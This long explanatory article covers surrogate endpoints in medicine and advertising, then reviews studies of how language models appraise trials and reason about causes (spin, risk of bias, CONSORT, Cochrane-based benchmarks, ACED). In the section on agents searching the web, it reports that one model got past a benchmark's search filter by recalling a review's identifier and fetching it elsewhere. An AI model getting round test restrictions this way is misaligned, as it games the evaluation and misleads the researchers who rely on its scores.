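Estimates of R² are rough. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials to test the calculation for yes-or-no markers. On average, the standard estimate was about 0.25 too low when the true R² was 0.95 and about 0.09 too high when the true R² was 0.30. An assistant should therefore look at the confidence interval and not reject a marker because its estimate narrowly misses a threshold.

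The fitted line also supplies the conversion that GRADE lacks, from a change in the marker to a change in the outcome. Take the invented sleep aid that raised melatonin by 30%. Suppose that earlier trials of similar products fitted this line:

extra minutes of sleep = 0.5 × percentage rise in melatonin − 5

The product would then be expected to add 10 minutes of sleep. The marker would have to rise by more than 10% for the product to add any sleep, and by 40% for it to add the 15 minutes that make it worth taking. Statisticians use the term "surrogate threshold effect" for the smallest change in a marker that predicts a real benefit. Allowing for the line's margin of error would raise the threshold.

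### Surrogates that work, and the cost of waiting

An assistant that rejected every surrogate would reject some of the best treatments in medicine. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as the standard example. Trials had amply shown that lowering blood pressure prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a company with a new blood pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

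Waiting for the final outcome can also delay a good treatment by years. In the HER2 trials, it took about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so a trial that waited for deaths would have taken roughly twice as long. Hsiao and Parast give the example of imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved early because it improved patients' blood counts and reduced the number of abnormal cells. Long-term studies later confirmed that patients lived longer.

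But one product's success does not guarantee that another product that changes the same marker will also help patients. Simvastatin cut cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30% in a trial that Fleming and DeMets cite. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin also lowers cholesterol, but it increased heart problems, perhaps by making blood clot more easily.

Diabetes drugs also differ in whether improving a surrogate endpoint improves patients' outcomes. The FDA approved Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and results two years later showed that it also reduced cardiovascular deaths (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025, *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*). Rosiglitazone also lowered blood glucose, but according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, it had no cardiovascular benefit and increased hospital admissions for heart failure.

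The same article reports that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overstate benefits by more than 40%. The margin of error extends down to 5%, so the 40% figure is a reason for some caution about effect sizes rather than a correction to apply to every trial.

### What FDA approval tells a buyer

The FDA sorts surrogates into three categories by the strength of the evidence. A validated surrogate can support traditional approval. A surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit can support only accelerated approval, a faster route created in 1992 for serious conditions without good treatments. A company that uses this route has to run further trials to confirm the benefit. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation and supports neither kind of approval.

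The FDA has published no minimum R² for markers, so researchers choose their own standards. For a test that detects leftover cancer cells in multiple myeloma, Ge and colleagues describe a team that required at least one R² estimate above 0.8 and none below 0.7 to call a surrogate validated. The "reasonably likely" category can be much looser, and includes pathological complete response in breast cancer, the marker with a trial-level R² of 0.03.

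In *SurroPilot*, Li and Wei (2026) count 31 cancer drugs and nine others whose accelerated approvals the FDA has withdrawn. These figures do not give a failure rate, because they leave out how many drugs received accelerated approval. Still, an assistant should check whether "FDA-approved" in an advert means that a drug helps patients or that it improves something likely to help them.

Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is the best-known recent dispute over a surrogate endpoint. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. One of its two main trials had found slower decline at the high dose and the other had not. The manufacturer gave up the drug in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to settle whether it worked. Hsiao and colleagues write that later results showed no effect on patients and that the manufacturer withdrew the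 drug, which makes the evidence sound less mixed than it was.

Two later drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, also clear plaque, and both slowed decline in their main trials. The FDA gave them traditional approval in 2023 and 2024. The effects were small. Over 18 months, patients on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale than those on placebo. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice such a difference, and whether it justifies the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

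An assistant advising a family should therefore distinguish three claims. It is well established that these drugs clear plaque. Two of them slow decline somewhat, which trials measured directly. Whether clearing more plaque would slow decline further is much less certain, because there have been too few trials to estimate that relationship reliably.

### Blood markers, usage and clicks

Prentice defines a surrogate relative to the treatments being compared, and this also applies outside medicine. When a seller offers a marker in place of the outcome, an assistant should ask whether that marker has predicted that outcome in randomised trials of that kind of product.

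Supplements often fail this test. A rise in a vitamin's blood level after taking a vitamin pill mainly shows that the body absorbs it. Even a marker much closer to the outcome can mislead. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* notes that fluoride treatment for osteoporosis increased both bone density and fractures.

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a change in such a marker should raise belief that a product works. Suppose that 90% of effective sleep aids raise melatonin, and 60% of useless ones do too. The Bayes factor is 90% ÷ 60% = 1.5, so a rise in melatonin increases a 20% belief that the product works to only 27%. If earlier trials had shown that 10% of useless sleep aids raise melatonin, the factor would be 9 and the belief would reach 69%.

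Software companies often report how much their products are used. The Tennessee trial gives some support for using this marker for maths practice, because it raised both practice time and test scores. In the Indian trial, a supervisor who made sure pupils used the same software raised scores several times as much, perhaps partly by helping them in other ways. Minutes of use therefore seem a reasonable sign that pupils are learning something, but a poor guide to how much. They would be a worse sign if the company had raised them with badges and daily reminders, which no trial here tested.

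Advertisers face the same problem with clicks. A misleading headline can attract many people who leave as soon as they see the product. In the 663 Facebook experiments, adverts raised early steps such as page views by a median of 29%, but purchases by only 5%. An assistant that assumed sales rose as much as page views would overestimate the increase in sales about sixfold. We can't tell from the medians whether the campaigns that raised page views most also raised purchases most. The platform could find out by plotting the experiments individually, as cancer researchers do with their trials.

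Often no suitable trials exist. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that an assistant can still ask:

- Could the product harm the outcome by a path that bypasses the marker?
- Could something else explain why the marker and the outcome go together?
- Could the product move the marker in one group of people while the marker matters only for another? (Reminders might add practice time mainly for pupils who already know the material.)

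The marker deserves some weight if the answer to all three questions is "probably not". Otherwise, the assistant should say that the benefit is unproven.

The agent should also ask why the seller used a surrogate at all. A cancer researcher may have to wait 13 years for enough deaths to compare two treatments, but a shop can count its sales within days and a school can see test results within a year. A seller that reports only clicks or minutes of use therefore has much less excuse.

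## How well language models appraise published trials

The wellness, Prevagen and heart-drug cases all required readers to look past a favourable result. Researchers have tested how well language models, the systems that AI assistants run on, can do this. Most of the tests use published medical trials, because experts have already appraised thousands of them and their judgements can serve as an answer key. A seller's brochure usually contains much less about methods than a journal article, so a model that struggles with the articles is unlikely to cope with the brochure.

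### Spin in cancer-trial abstracts

Spin is wording that makes a trial's result look more favourable than the data justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested how 22 models respond to spin, using 30 abstracts from cancer trials. In each trial the treatment had made no significant difference to any main outcome, but the abstract overstated its benefits. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues had edited each abstract into a neutral version of about the same length for a 2014 experiment on human readers. They had also replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers could not answer from memory.

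One pair of abstracts describes a trial of two breast cancer drugs in 400 women. The drugs did not differ significantly in how long they held the disease back (p = 0.43). The spun abstract concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other drug, while the neutral one concludes that it was "not more effective". Only the neutral abstract gives the death rates, which were 35.4% on treatment A and 33.5% on the other drug. The two versions can therefore differ in which results they include as well as in tone, so the experiment partly tests resistance to cherry-picking.

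Yun and colleagues first defined spin and asked each model whether an abstract contained any. The models averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97% and GPT-4o Mini scored 85%, but a few models gave the same answer to every abstract. Extra training on medical text did not help, as medical models averaged 63% and general models with downloadable weights averaged 64%.

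They then asked each model to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the spun version than for the neutral one.

| Who rated the treatment | Extra points for the spun version |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and cancer researchers, in Boutron's experiment | 0.71 |
| Models with no extra help | 3.38 |
| Models reminded of their own verdict on spin | 2.59 |
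| Models told correctly whether the abstract contained spin | 1.94 |
| Models asked for a verdict on spin and a rating in one answer | 1.14 |

Spin influenced every model more than it influenced the human experts, including the six models that had detected spin with over 80% accuracy. A model can therefore label an abstract as spun and still rate the treatment without correcting for the spin. Spin also raised the experts' opinion of the treatment, though they thought the spun trials were less rigorous than the neutral ones.

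The basic prompt may explain part of the gap. It asked for only a number, which gave the model no chance to compare the wording with the figures. The combined prompt had the model first judge whether the abstract was spun, and told it that spun abstracts deserve more scepticism. This removed about two-thirds of the effect.

A smaller gap does not always mean better appraisal, because a model that gave every treatment a zero would show no gap and would look immune to spin. All 30 trials had failed on their main outcomes, so the experiment could not show whether the sceptical prompt would also make models reject a treatment that works. In one example, the combined prompt cut GPT-4o Mini's rating of a spun abstract from 7 to 4 and also cut its rating of the neutral version from 3 to 2.

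Spin also carried over into simplified summaries. Yun and colleagues had each model summarise the abstracts for a fifth-grader, and three models, but no human readers, then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. The ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The size of the gap depended mostly on which model did the rating, so it is unclear whether the summaries softened or strengthened the spin.

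To see whether the problem went beyond cancer, Yun and colleagues added 150 spun abstracts on orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. Spin added only 1.99 points in these abstracts, perhaps because GPT-4o edited less thoroughly than people had. The models' average accuracy at detecting spin fell to 60%, too low for their warnings to be much use, and reminding them of their own verdicts no longer helped.

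All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer models reason at length before answering, which might give them the benefit of the combined prompt even without that prompt. This is a guess, and reasoning gave no consistent gain in the tests of evidence synthesis described below.

### Grading risk of bias

RoB 2, the tool for randomised trials, splits an appraisal into 22 questions in five domains, which makes it easier to see where a model goes wrong. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those of trained reviewers on 245 reports of trials in children. The table gives the F1 scores of the three models that could take in a full report. In this case, F1 is close to the share of questions that the model answered as the reviewers did.

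| Domain | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The scores are more reliable for comparing domains than for measuring accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score was 0.71, lower than its score in every domain, so the overall and domain scores cannot come from the same calculation.

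Selection of the reported result, the domain that covers cherry-picking within a trial, was the hardest for all three models. Chintalapati and colleagues suggest that its questions may require information from outside the report, such as the researchers' original plan. Randomisation is easier because one sentence about a computer-generated list can settle the question. For missing data, a model may have to calculate the dropout rate from numbers in different parts of the report.

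The outcome measurement domain seems to be an exception to this pattern, since it requires judging whether knowing the treatment could have influenced an assessor. But reviewers rated nearly four in five trials as low risk in that domain, so a model could do well by rarely finding a problem.

Tests with simpler checklists have produced better results. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that two early models matched human reviewers on more than 84.5% of judgements about 30 trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* contrasts such checklists, which rely on finding explicit statements, with RoB 2. One team found accuracy as low as 57% in some RoB 2 domains. With a checklist, a reviewer may only have to check whether the report describes concealed allocation, while RoB 2 also requires judging whether missing data probably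 depended on how ill people were, which no sentence in the report will state.

A model can also be accurate overall but do poorly on a particular item. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, three models were 81% to 83% accurate on 30 non-randomised studies. But on the item about how a study selected its population, sensitivity (the share of positive cases a model caught) was 92% for Moonshot-v1 and only 55% for ChatGPT-4o.

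In *ROBOTO2*, the models' errors mostly judged trials too harshly. The strongest models tended to answer "no information" when the report did contain the answer. In a separate set of 276 trials, the automated system rated 101 as high risk, but reviewers who had seen its suggestions rated only 47 that way. The scoring rule magnifies such errors because the worst of the five domains sets the overall rating. If a model wrongly marked down one sound domain in ten, and the errors were independent, it would mark down 41% of completely sound trials (1 − 0.9⁵).

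Longer excerpts reduced the problem somewhat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall score rose from 0.60 when it saw only the most relevant paragraph to 0.71 when it saw the whole report. An assistant that reads only a few matching passages from a document, as many do to save money, may therefore appraise it less well than one that reads it all.

The reviewers were an imperfect standard too. When two reviewers independently assessed 20 reports, their kappa was 0.40, so some of the models' "errors" were probably defensible readings. To deal with such disagreement, researchers who had Claude, Gemini and GPT apply ROBINS-I to 171 non-randomised studies used only studies that two human teams had rated alike. That makes the answer key more reliable, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases.

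### Noticing what a report leaves out

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) found that models are poor at spotting omissions, despite their tendency to answer "no information". Experts checked 150 trial reports against the 37 items of CONSORT, the standard list of what such a report should contain, and 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then did the same.

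Accuracy alone would be misleading here, because the experts judged 70% of the items adequately reported, and a model could reach 70% by approving everything. He and colleagues therefore calculated a separate F1 score for each type of answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For omissions, precision is the share of a model's reported omissions that are real, and recall is the share of real omissions that it reports. The best models scored above 0.85 on items that were present. GPT-5 mini had the highest score on missing or inadequate items, at 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166.

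The most common mistake was to treat "not reported" as "not applicable". If a report never mentioned whether the trial's methods had changed, models tended to conclude that the item did not apply, but under CONSORT the omission is a fault. Models also confused related safeguards, citing a random sequence as proof that recruiters could not foresee the next assignment, even though preventing that is a separate requirement.

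Differences in how the researchers asked their questions may explain why models looked too suspicious in one study and too trusting in the other. Chintalapati and colleagues asked each question separately and offered "no information" as an answer. In the study by He and colleagues, models had to list the problems in the whole report, and anything a model left off the list counted as adequate, so a model that stopped early would seem to approve the rest. If this explanation is right, an assistant should go through a seller's evidence item by item, because it will miss a lot if it is only asked to "list any problems".

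### Drawing a conclusion from several studies

A buyer usually wants to know what the evidence shows as a whole. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 25 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions on how a treatment compares with an alternative for a given outcome. The possible answers are higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect and insufficient data.

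Of the models, DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the Cochrane reviews on 62.4% of questions, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. The best human expert, working under a time limit, scored higher but still below 75%. The task was hard partly because the models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and an abstract rarely contains everything a Cochrane reviewer would have used.

The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", and their accuracy fell as the Cochrane reviewers' certainty fell. In one example, two studies compared early and delayed HIV treatment in people who also had a fungal infection. One found a significantly higher risk of a dangerous immune reaction with early treatment, and the other found no significant difference. The model's answer was "higher". The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people making the rather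 subjective diagnosis knew which treatment each patient had received.

Models also missed real effects. Three trials compared two ways for untrained bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival. The model concluded that there was no difference. When the reviewers combined the trials, survival was 21% higher with continuous chest compressions (confidence interval 1% to 46%). Trials that are inconclusive individually can show an effect when combined, so an assistant that counts each one as a failure will reject products that work.

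Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence, but the lack of scepticism persisted. Reasoning models were not consistently better than others, and further training on medical text usually made models worse.

DeepSeek V3 answered each review's question from each study alone, and a study counted as agreeing with the review if that answer matched the review's conclusion. When the model was then given all the studies together, it was right 92% of the time if every study agreed and 41% of the time if none did. The 92% mostly shows that a model that gets the answer from each study separately also gets it from the full set. The 41% is more informative and somewhat encouraging, because in those cases the model found the right answer in the full set after missing it in every single study.

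Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, tested how much models trust the abstracts they are given. Seven models wrote the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones), and a panel of three models, one of which was also among the seven, scored the results from 0 to 5. When the models had the relevant abstracts, Gemini Flash 2.5 scored highest, at 3.17. Ha and colleagues then reversed the factual claims in every abstract, so that a helpful drug appeared useless or harmful. Every model wrote up the false findings as a coherent conclusion, and scores fell to about 1, lower than when models had seen only the title.

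Ha and colleagues call this a failure to reject misinformation, which it would be for an assistant facing a dishonest seller. But the reversed abstracts mostly agreed with one another, and the main sign of trouble was that they conflicted with what the model had learned in training. An assistant that overruled unanimous studies because they contradicted its training would also have dismissed CAST, which found that widely used heart drugs were killing patients. The better response is probably to report the conflict and check the original papers. The test is also poor evidence of how sceptical models are of weak methods, because the falsified abstracts did not describe worse trials.

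### Finding the evidence as well

MedEvidence and MedMeta give models the relevant studies or a collection that contains them. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) instead had agents search the open web. Their Princeton benchmark turns more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and compares each answer with the reviewers' conclusion.

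An agent can cheat on such a test by finding the review, so Jung and colleagues filtered the search results to exclude Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed the filter once by recalling a review's identifier and using it to fetch the article from another database. The researchers then blocked that route. The filtered test is closer to a buyer's situation, because independent reviews of a particular mattress or software package rarely exist, though an agent working for a real user should find a good review if there is one.

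The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored an F1 of 0.337 under these conditions. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the answer covers, and precision includes a penalty for contradictions:

precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports five, contradicts one and does not mention four. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If it covers 30% of the review's facts, its F1 is 0.36. An answer can therefore score in this range with few errors if it omits most of the conclusion and adds points the reviewers never addressed.

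In *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, Jung and colleagues also tested three products that people already use, this time without blocking the Cochrane reviews. At least one claim contradicted the Cochrane review in 50.8% of answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, 56.3% from Google AI Overview and 59.0% from Google AI Mode. These rates depend partly on length, because an answer with more claims has more chances to contain an error. If an answer made 14 claims and each had an independent 5% chance of contradicting the review, about half of all answers would contain a contradiction. Some contradictions may also be correct, because a newer trial can overturn an old review. Even so, a user who acts on a wrong claim is misled even if the rest of the answer is right.

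### Evidence grades inside a model

A model might represent the strength of evidence internally without expressing it in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such representations in 22 models. The test used 20,611 short clinical claims whose evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. The grades came from two US expert panels on prevention, an automated database of trials called Trialstreamer, and a list of medical practices that later trials had overturned.

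When a model reads a claim, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Tayebi Arasteh trained a simple weighted formula to predict each claim's grade from the activations at the end of the claim. The formula's AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that it scores a claim with a given grade above a claim without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The median AUROC across the models was 71.8, and every model's was above 50.

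Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state the grade. Their median accuracy was 22.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options and 47.1% for the formula. Eight worked examples in the prompt did not help. The comparison excludes the six models that gave no usable answers without examples.

The accuracy gap exaggerates how much better the formula was than the models at grading claims. About 49% of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have been more accurate than the formula. The formula was trained on thousands of examples that showed how common each grade was, and the models did not have this information. Rank correlation, which measures whether higher predictions go with higher grades, is a fairer comparison. It was still higher for the formula (0.34) than for the models' stated grades (about zero).

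Several controls then tested what the formula was picking up.

| What predicted the grade | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 71.8 |
| Counts of words and letter sequences in the claim, with no language model | 78.9 |
| Activations, within a single source of grades | 59.9 |
| Activations, on medical topics absent from training | 58.0 |
| Activations, on a grading system absent from training | 52.0 |

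Simple word counts predicted the grades better than the activations did, and adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the predictions for any of the 22 models. The signal therefore largely reflected the vocabulary of the claim. It also disappeared when the formula had to predict grades from a system that was not used to fit it. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the clearest signal, which suggests that the signal did not come from an understanding of evidence. When Tayebi Arasteh pushed six models' activations towards a higher grade, the models' stated certainty changed no more than it did after a push in a random direction.

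These results weaken the case that models already encode how strong evidence is and only need to be asked in the right way. The formula separated weakly supported claims from stronger ones with an AUROC of 69.2, so one like it could still flag some claims for checking. But a simple text classifier would do about as well, and a seller could probably get a weak claim past either by copying the vocabulary of well-supported ones.

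The models' stated grades may be better than they look, because the answer key is questionable. Trialstreamer supplied 96% of the graded claims, and their grades depend on how each trial's automated risk-of-bias score ranked within the database. The models saw only a sentence about the finding, and even an expert could hardly guess the rank from that. Roughly three-quarters of the "high" claims were about practices that later trials overturned, but they kept their grade from before the reversal. A model that correctly remembered the reversal and answered "very low" would have been marked wrong.

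The panel also contained no frontier model. All 22 models were ones that anyone can download, with at most 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot read the activations of the strongest commercial systems, but they can still ask those systems for a grade. A fairer test would give those systems the trial report first.

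## How well language models reason about causes: the ACED benchmark and its predecessors

A model that appraises a published trial can rely on the trial's vocabulary or on what it learned about the treatment in training. To test causal reasoning more directly, researchers invent situations and set the causes, so they know the right answer. Two collections of such puzzles, CLadder and Corr2Cause, appeared in 2023, and much of the later work builds on them or disputes what they measure.

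### The puzzles of 2023

CLadder is a program that generates yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a few factors and how they affect one another, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. Some questions are about what tends to occur together, others are about what would happen if someone intervened, and others are about what would have happened if events had gone differently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that every question supplies all the information needed to answer it, which a seller's dossier rarely does.

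Corr2Cause works in the opposite direction. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models only a list of correlations and asked whether a stated cause follows from them. Their items use letters for the variables, which this example replaces with names. Suppose that only three things matter: whether a pupil has a tutor, whether the pupil uses some maths software, and the pupil's test score. Tutoring and software use each correlate with scores but not with each other. The model must say whether it follows that the software directly affects scores.

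If scores influenced who used the software, tutored pupils would also differ from other pupils in their software use, because tutoring and scores are correlated. The pattern fits only if tutoring and the software each affect scores.

Now suppose that all three correlate, but software users score no better than non-users with the same amount of tutoring. It does not follow that tutoring is a confounder, affecting both software use and scores, because Jin and colleagues count a conclusion as valid only if it holds in every causal arrangement that fits the correlations. Confounding fits, but so does a chain in which using the software prompts parents to hire a tutor, who then raises scores. A buyer would use common sense to decide which is likelier, but the puzzle deliberately excludes it. The puzzle also assumes that there are no hidden causes, whereas hidden causes were probably the main source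 of error in the wellness studies.

Early models did badly. The best of the 17 had an F1 score of 0.33 and GPT-4 had 0.29, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.26. Fine-tuning raised scores above 0.9, but they fell sharply when Jin and colleagues reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

Later results depend heavily on how researchers pose the task. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It scored 0.66 with a single prompt that gave a standard procedure for working from correlations to causes, and 0.84 when the researchers split the procedure into four prompts. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026), GLM-5.1 scored only 0.34 when asked directly. It scored 0.93 when it answered only single questions about what would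 change if someone set one variable, and an outside program combined the answers. Models seem able to do many of the individual steps but struggle to organise the whole procedure themselves.

### Memorised graphs and shortcuts

Another kind of test gives a model the names of real variables and asks it to draw the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Many researchers took their graphs from BNLearn, a public collection dating from the 1990s. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) checked whether GPT-4 already knew these graphs. Given only the name of one dataset, "Cancer", it listed every variable correctly. Given the variables but no arrows, it drew every arrow in three of the smaller graphs.

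A model could not work out a dataset's exact list of variables from its name, though it might guess the arrows between them from general knowledge, such as that smoking causes cancer. On a newer graph about Alzheimer's disease, a language-model method scored an F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.93 on an old graph of similar size. A harder subject may explain part of that gap, because the five experts who helped build the Alzheimer's graph disagreed about many of the arrows.

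CLadder was supposed to avoid this problem by generating new questions on demand. Recent models regularly score above 90% on it, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that its questions contain shortcuts. Comparing just the first two probabilities gives the right answer to many questions about a treatment's effect. A random forest, a simple statistical model made of many decision trees, scored 87% using surface features of the questions.

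Clarke and colleagues then deleted text that a proper solution requires. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph, or both lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If two numbers determine the answer to nearly every question of a given type, a model that reasons well could also keep its score by assuming the simplest causal story, so these small drops are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance after further deletions that left too little information to calculate an answer. That result is harder to reconcile with good reasoning, although everyday variable names could support an educated guess.

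On CounterBench, a similar test by another team, the leading models' scores fell to between 49% and 52%, no better than chance. The random forest trained on CLadder still scored 79%. The two tests therefore share surface patterns that the language models were not using, so the models' high CLadder scores must rest on something else. Clarke and colleagues think the models rely on patterns specific to CLadder, possibly learned from its many public copies, but they can't confirm this without the companies' training data. Either way, a high CLadder score is little evidence that an assistant would spot a confounded comparison.

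### Simpson's paradox and misleading names

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested errors closer to those in sellers' evidence. In their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, a model receives a table of raw data and must judge whether a treatment affects an outcome. One of its 15 challenges is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the whole group reverses within every subgroup. The numbers below are invented.

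| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients who recovered | 64 of 80 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Old patients who recovered | 8 of 20 (40%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All patients who recovered | 72 of 100 (72%) | 53 of 100 (53%) |

The drug appears to raise recovery by 19 points overall, but within each age group, recovery is 5 points lower among patients who took it. Age is a confounder because young patients recover more often and were also more likely to take the drug. A seller could mislead buyers by publishing only the bottom row, even though its numbers are accurate.

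Du and colleagues asked each question in five versions. The easiest names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, and the hardest gives no hints, much like a user asking "does this work?" The best of the ten models, o4-mini, earned 61% of the available points on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest. Letting it write and run code raised its score on the hardest versions to 33%. Some of the drop between easy and hard versions may come from models losing points for omitting steps that the harder versions don't request.

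In a smaller demonstration, Du and colleagues gave three models data about a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink beneficial when it was called HealthPlus and harmful when it was called UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial every time, which would not help a buyer tell good products from bad ones. All three models were right in two cases out of four.

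The models also raised false alarms. Every model tested attributed differences in success rates for Dutch research grants to either bias against women or Simpson's paradox. Du and colleagues concluded that the data supported neither explanation, because the differences were small enough to be due to chance. An assistant that has learned to name Simpson's paradox also needs to check whether it is present in the data.

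### How ACED works

In all these tests, someone else has already collected the evidence. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to collect it themselves. Each main task simulates a production system, such as a greenhouse, fermentation plant or data centre, whose output has dropped. The agent has to find out why and recommend a fix.

The system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. A few of the controls are levers, which act on the hidden cause of the loss. Others relieve its symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The agent can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400 and measure the results. It can run up to 15 of these experiments and analyze the results with code.

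In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at about 12 pulses a day, when about 26 would be best. The wrong setting leads, through a chain of hidden steps, to a nutrient problem that damages the leaves and cuts the yield. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with the yield, but only because both depend on when growers planted each group. An agent that changed whatever correlated best with the yield could waste its experiments on temperature and moisture.

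The names and units are realistic, but Chen and colleagues assign the causal roles at random. In another greenhouse, irrigation might be harmless and something else might cause the problem. They do this to guard against memorisation, since knowing about real greenhouses doesn't help a model identify which control matters.

They grade each fix by simulating it on the system's true objective, which the agent never sees. The agent sees only a reported outcome, which normally follows the true objective but in some systems does not. The share of the possible benefit that a fix recovers is:

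B = (U(agent's fix) − U(no change)) ÷ (U(best fix) − U(no change))

U is the average true objective under a given choice, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose the greenhouse yields 690 grams per square metre per week with no change and 1,040 with the best fix. If the agent's fix yields 970, then B is 280 ÷ 350, or 0.8. This fix fails because B must be at least 0.9, which here requires a yield of at least 1,005.

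The agent must also explain the cause by naming a signal that marks the hidden problem (leaf damage, in this case), listing the decoys that correlate with the outcome without affecting it, and stating which way each lever works. The explanation's score is the average over these items and must reach 0.8. With one lever and everything else right, an agent that named only one of two decoys would get 0.5 for that item and pass with an average of 0.83. If it got the signal wrong instead, it would score at most 0.67 and fail. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

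### Results by type of problem

GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its answers accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%, each averaged over three runs on the same 54 systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models had less than 4% accepted. Results varied a lot between runs, with GPT-6.1 Sol getting 43%, 22% and 31% in its three.

A second part of the benchmark gives agents specific questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. Agents can still request data, but they no longer have to work out what to investigate. On the simplest questions, where guessing would score about 50%, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with at least one version of the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on the harder questions too, at 90%, but it almost never repaired a system. As in CausalPitfalls, models do much better when told what to look for.

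Each system contains one of nine causal problems. The table gives the share of systems for which the recommended fix passed, whether or not the explanation did.

| Problem | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control moves the reported outcome but not the true objective | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Only one setting can reach the hidden cause | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| The records leave out some of the units | 58% | 56% | 50% |
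| A confounded signal looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Confounding makes the right change look harmful | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Too much of the right treatment hurts | 37% | 72% | 61% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The Opus figures come from 60 systems of each type. The GPT figures come from three runs on each of only six systems per type, so 6% is one success in 18 attempts and small differences mean little.

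The first row is the surrogate problem, and agents handled it fairly well, though they may not have recognised it. An agent that happened to find the control that worked first could pass without noticing that another control changed only the reading. Agents also had many other signals to compare, unlike a buyer who sees a single marker.

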